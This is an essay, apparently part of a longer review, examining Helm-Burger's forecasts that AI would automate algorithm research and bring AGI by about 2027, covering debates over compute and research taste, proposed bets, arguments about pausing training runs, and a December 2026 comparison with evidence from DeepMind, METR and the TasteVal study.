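Ryan Greenblatt, whose prediction of a tenfold increase in research labor had started the argument, replied that most of the labor in AI research is engineering. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year to run, comparable to an employee's pay. He accepted that a shortage of compute might keep progress from increasing as much as labor.

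When Ruthenis asked for counterarguments, Helm-Burger agreed with all of Ruthenis's points "to some degree" but argued that the shortage of compute depends on what labs choose to test. Trying a small change on a very large model takes a lot of compute and little of a researcher's time, while trying many unfamiliar ideas on small models takes little compute and a lot of a researcher's time. Helm-Burger guessed that labs put 63% of their compute into training, 33% into inference (running models for users) and 4% into experiments. If a lab moved all its training compute to experiments, experiments would get 67%, more than 16 times as much as before.

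That multiple depends heavily on the 4%, which is a guess. If experiments already got 20% and inference still got 33%, the same change would give only 3.4 times as much. It is also a one-time gain, and the lab would have to stop training new models to get it.

Ruthenis replied that judging unfamiliar ideas takes even more research taste. When a new architecture fails, somebody has to work out whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. Ruthenis would not trust a typical researcher to pick out the good ideas from the neuroscience literature, let alone an AI system of that time. Researchers tested AI's research taste directly in 2026. Helm-Burger admitted that the research directions language models proposed were mostly bad, but thought they were easy enough to produce and filter that the effort could still be worthwhile. Human researchers also have to make large personal sacrifices to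 move into a different field, which AI systems do not.

Ruthenis then asked if Helm-Burger expected the acceleration to come from labs exploring more widely, whether or not AI did the research. "Yeah, pretty much," Helm-Burger answered, with a confidence of "Maybe 75%?" This is a significant concession, because labs could have explored more widely at any time without AI agents. So the forecast depends on a business decision as well as on what AI can do. Helm-Burger accepted elsewhere that anyone who doubts the labs will change their priorities should also doubt the acceleration.

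Helm-Burger said they mostly agreed with Ruthenis, except for their private views about particular neglected approaches. If those approaches failed, Helm-Burger's timeline would lengthen to 5–10 years. Readers who don't know what the approaches are have not seen them fail, so they need not adopt the longer timeline. But by Helm-Burger's account, these readers have much less reason to adopt the shorter one.

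### Whether both routes have to fail

Helm-Burger argued that AGI can be "not-soon" only if both scaling and algorithm research fail. If labs never change their priorities, that is probably because scaling keeps working, which would also bring AGI soon. If scaling stops working, the labs will turn to algorithm research.

If these are the only two routes, and "fail" means not producing AGI soon, the claim is true by definition. Its force comes from how unlikely a double failure sounds, and that depends on whether the failures are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scaling has a 60% chance of failing and research a 50% chance. If the two are independent, both fail 30% of the time. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a compute shortage that hurts both:

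| | Scaling fails | Research fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shortage | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| No shortage | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 44% |

Each route is as likely to fail as before, but the chance that both fail rises from 30% to 44%, so the chance of AGI soon falls from 70% to 56%.

A failure of scaling could also make research more likely to succeed. Helm-Burger expects researchers and compute to move into research whenever scaling disappoints. If they do, research might fail in only 30% of those cases, and both routes would fail only 18% of the time.

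The cycle begins with scaling, which is a reason to expect the failures to occur together. If scaling stalls before AI agents become useful researchers, people will have to search for better algorithms themselves. One LessWrong commenter saw no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years in that case, because neuroscience is an old field and its researchers have not yet found the brain's core algorithm. Helm-Burger's argument is much stronger if scaling stalls after the agents become useful.

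### What Helm-Burger keeps private

When a commenter asked Helm-Burger why they believed easy algorithmic gains remained, Helm-Burger said the answer was a detailed two-hour lecture with dozens of academic papers in its bibliography. They give the lecture only to people they trust not to spread the details, because explaining the ideas could help others build more capable AI. They accepted that without details or sources the public had only an "unsupported opinion", and offered to bet on it.

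This secrecy is consistent with the forecast, because someone who believes a few neglected ideas could lead to AGI within years has a good reason not to publish them. But outsiders can't check whether the ideas are new, whether others have tried them, or whether they still work at larger scale. Nesov had warned that many published improvements disappear at scale or don't add up when developers combine them, and private ideas have had even less scrutiny. A bet would show how confident Helm-Burger is, but not why. If the ideas fail, outsiders may never find out, since only people who know about the experiments could tell.

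### Pausing large training runs

Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to pause the largest training runs. Helm-Burger argues that a pause would bring AGI closer. Helm-Burger sees large runs as a symptom of progress rather than its main cause, and transformer-based language models as a very inefficient route to AGI. If labs could not train bigger models, they would shift researchers and compute to finding better algorithms. The first large run after the pause might then produce a model "thousands or millions of times more capable" than current ones.

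Helm-Burger thinks that to slow progress, governments would also have to move the labs' researchers and compute from research to other work, which is much harder to enforce. Banning all AI research would mean controlling access to personal computers everywhere, because research doesn't need large blocks of compute.

The argument depends on the same disputed points as the rest of the forecast. A pause might push labs to explore more widely, which would help if wider exploration could make progress much faster. But a pause would make the most valuable ideas harder to recognize if their value shows only at large scale. A pause that came early enough would also stop the cycle at its first step, since labs could not scale up the agents meant to do the research. Helm-Burger acknowledges that this makes a pause tempting, but still expects the shift of talent into research to outweigh it.

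## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

### The bet offered to Samo Burja

The analyst Samo Burja said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI arriving in the next 20 to 50 years, but not in the next five. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against Burja's $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Helm-Burger must have written the post after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because it mentions the hype around chat models, so the five years can't end before late 2027.

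Helm-Burger agreed with Burja that AGI would take fundamental advances beyond transformers, that such advances usually come slowly, and that the rush to sell better chatbots was distracting the top scientists. But Helm-Burger disagreed on two key points, arguing that language models would become powerful research tools and speed up the search for algorithms, starting from a handful of human ideas, and that neuroscience had made key breakthroughs in the previous five years that nobody had tested in machine learning at scale.

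Helm-Burger's offer to risk $1,000 to win $100 doesn't prove that they were 91% sure of winning, although the bet makes financial sense only at that level of confidence or higher. Helm-Burger had left a well-paid job to work on AI safety and couldn't afford a large bet, and said they offered 10:1 odds to make a small one interesting. Someone who was 70% sure would expect to lose $230, which might be worth paying for a public debate.

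Helm-Burger suggested settling the bet with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the date of AGI. A reader complained that the post did not lay out the criteria. Burja does not appear to have replied, so the bet was probably never made.

### Whether a bet on AGI can be fair

Under the December 2024 answer, Helm-Burger challenged critics to propose a bet. One skeptic thought AGI was a long way off but would probably kill everyone if it came soon. The skeptic worried that a bet would be unfair to Helm-Burger, because if the skeptic lost, they would probably be dead and never have to pay. If the chance of death after losing were 80%, for example, the expected payment on a $100 stake would be only $20.

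Helm-Burger replied that they were optimistic about muddling through with partly aligned AI, technical controls and strict laws. They also preferred to bet reputation on the near future, because they wanted decision-makers to listen to them in time for it to matter if they were right, and to someone with better models if they were wrong. The two then agreed to bet 600 reputation points against 200.

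The economist Bryan Caplan describes another solution in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, in which the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money before the expected disaster, and pays back more if it doesn't come. Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 about whether humans would still live on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar bet on AGI, taking $1,000 in advance and promising to pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030.

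Helm-Burger offered Burja a bet in which Burja would pay $100 at the start and receive $1,100 if five years passed without AGI. Paying at the start avoids the problem that a dead loser can't pay, though Burja would have to trust Helm-Burger to have the money. This arrangement doesn't work for bets on reputation, because nobody can give up reputation in advance.

### Verdicts on the forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
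|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 can improve itself for at least a few rounds (2023) | None given; GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | Missed |
| AI gets dramatically better at guiding itself through long, open-ended tasks (December 2024) | December 2025 | Partly met |
| AI automates the search for algorithms, with strong gains even at constant compute (2024) | End of 2027 | Partly met |
| AGI (December 2024 and January 2025) | About 2027, or early 2028 at the latest | Not yet due |
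| 2026 to 2027 brings as much progress as all earlier history, and ASI becomes possible (December 2024) | Before 2028 | Not yet due |
| AGI within five years (the Burja offer) | Late 2027 at the earliest | Not yet due |
| The worst-case scenario for AI and biotechnology, at "above 1%" (2024) | Late 2029 | Not yet due |
| Anyone with a personal computer can create a human-level digital being | Mid-2030s | Not yet due |

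The GPT-5 forecast is the clearest miss. Nobody appears to have shown GPT-5 improving itself over several rounds, and newer models have replaced it. A lab might have managed it by spending millions of dollars, as Helm-Burger imagined, but that possibility isn't enough to justify a 95% forecast.

The forecast about long tasks was much more accurate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin says that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in between, and programmers found they could leave it to work on substantial projects alone. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI could complete grew six- to eightfold over the year. Helm-Burger had also attributed the earlier weakness to training rather than architecture. This is consistent with Wiblin's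 view that there was no better explanation he knew of for the improvement than scaling and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts).

These tasks were mostly well specified, but Helm-Burger's forecast was about open-ended ones. Well into 2026, AI systems were doing badly at running businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired staff and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Another AI managed a shop in San Francisco, whose balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, but Wiblin noted that the AI running the shop gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

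### Whether AI has automated the search for algorithms

Helm-Burger's central forecast was that a model with the capabilities he expected of GPT-5 or GPT-6 could automate the search for algorithms, and that this would bring large gains without more compute. GPT-6 now exists, and AI does a growing share of research at the leading labs. The labs' evidence conflicts on how much this has sped up progress.

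Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI automated some of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Helm-Burger had predicted gains that did not need more compute.

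At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not four rounds of self-improvement.

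Both statements can be true. AI might do much of the work on each new model while overall progress stays steady, because each advance takes more work than the last. Things may also have changed between the two statements. On speed, I would give more weight to the October report, because Google tracked its progress with an index, while Kavukcuoglu was giving a judgment about causes.

The best evidence for acceleration is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

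If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI made progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been, and twice as fast if it caused all of the increase. In 2024 Helm-Burger estimated the boost from coding assistants at 5–20%, and thought a jump to more than 100% could start explosive progress. Anthropic may be getting close to that threshold. But the boost could be as little as 13%, at the bottom of METR's range.

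Model size may explain part of the speed-up. By Anthropic's own capability index, Claude Mythos made about six months of progress in three, but it was rumored to have five times as many parameters as earlier models. Wiblin reported in July that progress seemed to return to its old rate in the two months after Mythos, even though Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily in their research. Two months is a short time, and METR's assessment is more recent. But the period METR assessed includes the Mythos jump, which came at least partly from scaling.

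The first crux of the Burja bet, that language models would become powerful research tools, has held up well. The second, which concerns neglected neuroscience, has little public support so far, since Google, METR and Wiblin explain recent gains without it. Wiblin also lists sample efficiency among the areas where AI was still far behind people in mid-2026, so the brain-like learning that Helm-Burger hoped for had not arrived.

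### What TasteVal measures

Thane Ruthenis had argued that research taste would limit the acceleration. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research taste, how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks and recruited 24 human experts, with at least two attempting each task. The experts and the AI models only described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent ran them on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing per attempt.

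Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model by how much compute it needed to match the best expert attempt. A model that reached the expert's final result in half the computing time would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled every three months since. GPT-5 came out during the slower period. OpenAI's earlier o1 model scored 0.07, and at that rate of growth GPT-5 would have scored only about 0.1. This helps explain why GPT-5 did not start improving itself.

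AI models are reaching good results much faster, but the quality of their final results, the best they can reach, has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The trend in quality matters more for Helm-Burger's forecast because breakthroughs should show up as better results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the submissions for new ideas. It found no major component that was absent from the published literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of new ideas may be due more to the tasks than to the models. The more efficient attempts mostly combined published methods, which is how Helm-Burger expects AI to exploit the innovation overhang.

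Mathematics offers a stronger example. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. AI has gone much further in mathematics since. The skeptic who bet reputation points against Helm-Burger had said that a better test would be AI doing serious intellectual work on real problems without human input, and these results come close to meeting it. But mathematical proofs don't need expensive experiments, so success in mathematics does not remove the compute limits on AI research.

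TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. Every task also ran on one chip, so the results don't test Ruthenis's objection that small experiments often mislead researchers about large models. Most real research lacks a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the older Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was just luck.

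Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an economic model of self-improving AI. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, algorithmic progress sustains itself under most of the model's assumptions. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself under far fewer of those assumptions, and under none once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Helm-Burger's cycle may therefore depend on removing nearly all the human work, which Google was still far from doing in October.

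### How 2027 looks to other forecasters

Helm-Burger's date is much less unusual than it was in 2024. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23* reports that Anthropic thinks it could fully automate AI research and development as soon as early 2027, and that OpenAI expects a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Those dates fit Helm-Burger's well, though companies have commercial reasons to sound optimistic about their products.

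Other forecasters expect a somewhat later date or give a wider range. In July, Wiblin thought full automation of AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that a slower takeoff would last until the mid-2030s. Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the US government, who wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

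Helm-Burger's date for ASI is still early compared with the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from Daniel Kokotajlo's group. With Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026, the model gives a median of mid-2030. Jaffe and Sherburn found that using the faster TasteVal trend moves the median to late 2028 and raises the chance of ASI before 2030 from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that the parts of research taste they didn't measure improve just as fast. Even this earlier median is about a year later than Helm-Burger's date.

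In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But they do not assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. Helm-Burger thought only social factors as extreme as a massive war or an enforced pause could change their own timelines. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AGI could arrive on Helm-Burger's date and still take much longer to transform society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which could delay AGI itself if AGI has to be good at both.

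### How the definition of AGI changes the verdict

Helm-Burger's forecast may already have come true early, on a loose definition. They described AI as "AGI for most stuff" at the start of 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. On GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time in mid-2026. But on AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of messy office work, the same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. The second result is hard to reconcile with AI that does nearly all intellectual work about as well as people.

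The definition matters even more for ASI. According to *After AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers define AGI as AI with roughly one person's general ability, and ASI as a system that outperforms large, well-organized groups of experts in almost every field. An AI could be far more capable than any single person, and so satisfy Helm-Burger's forecast, without meeting this definition of ASI.
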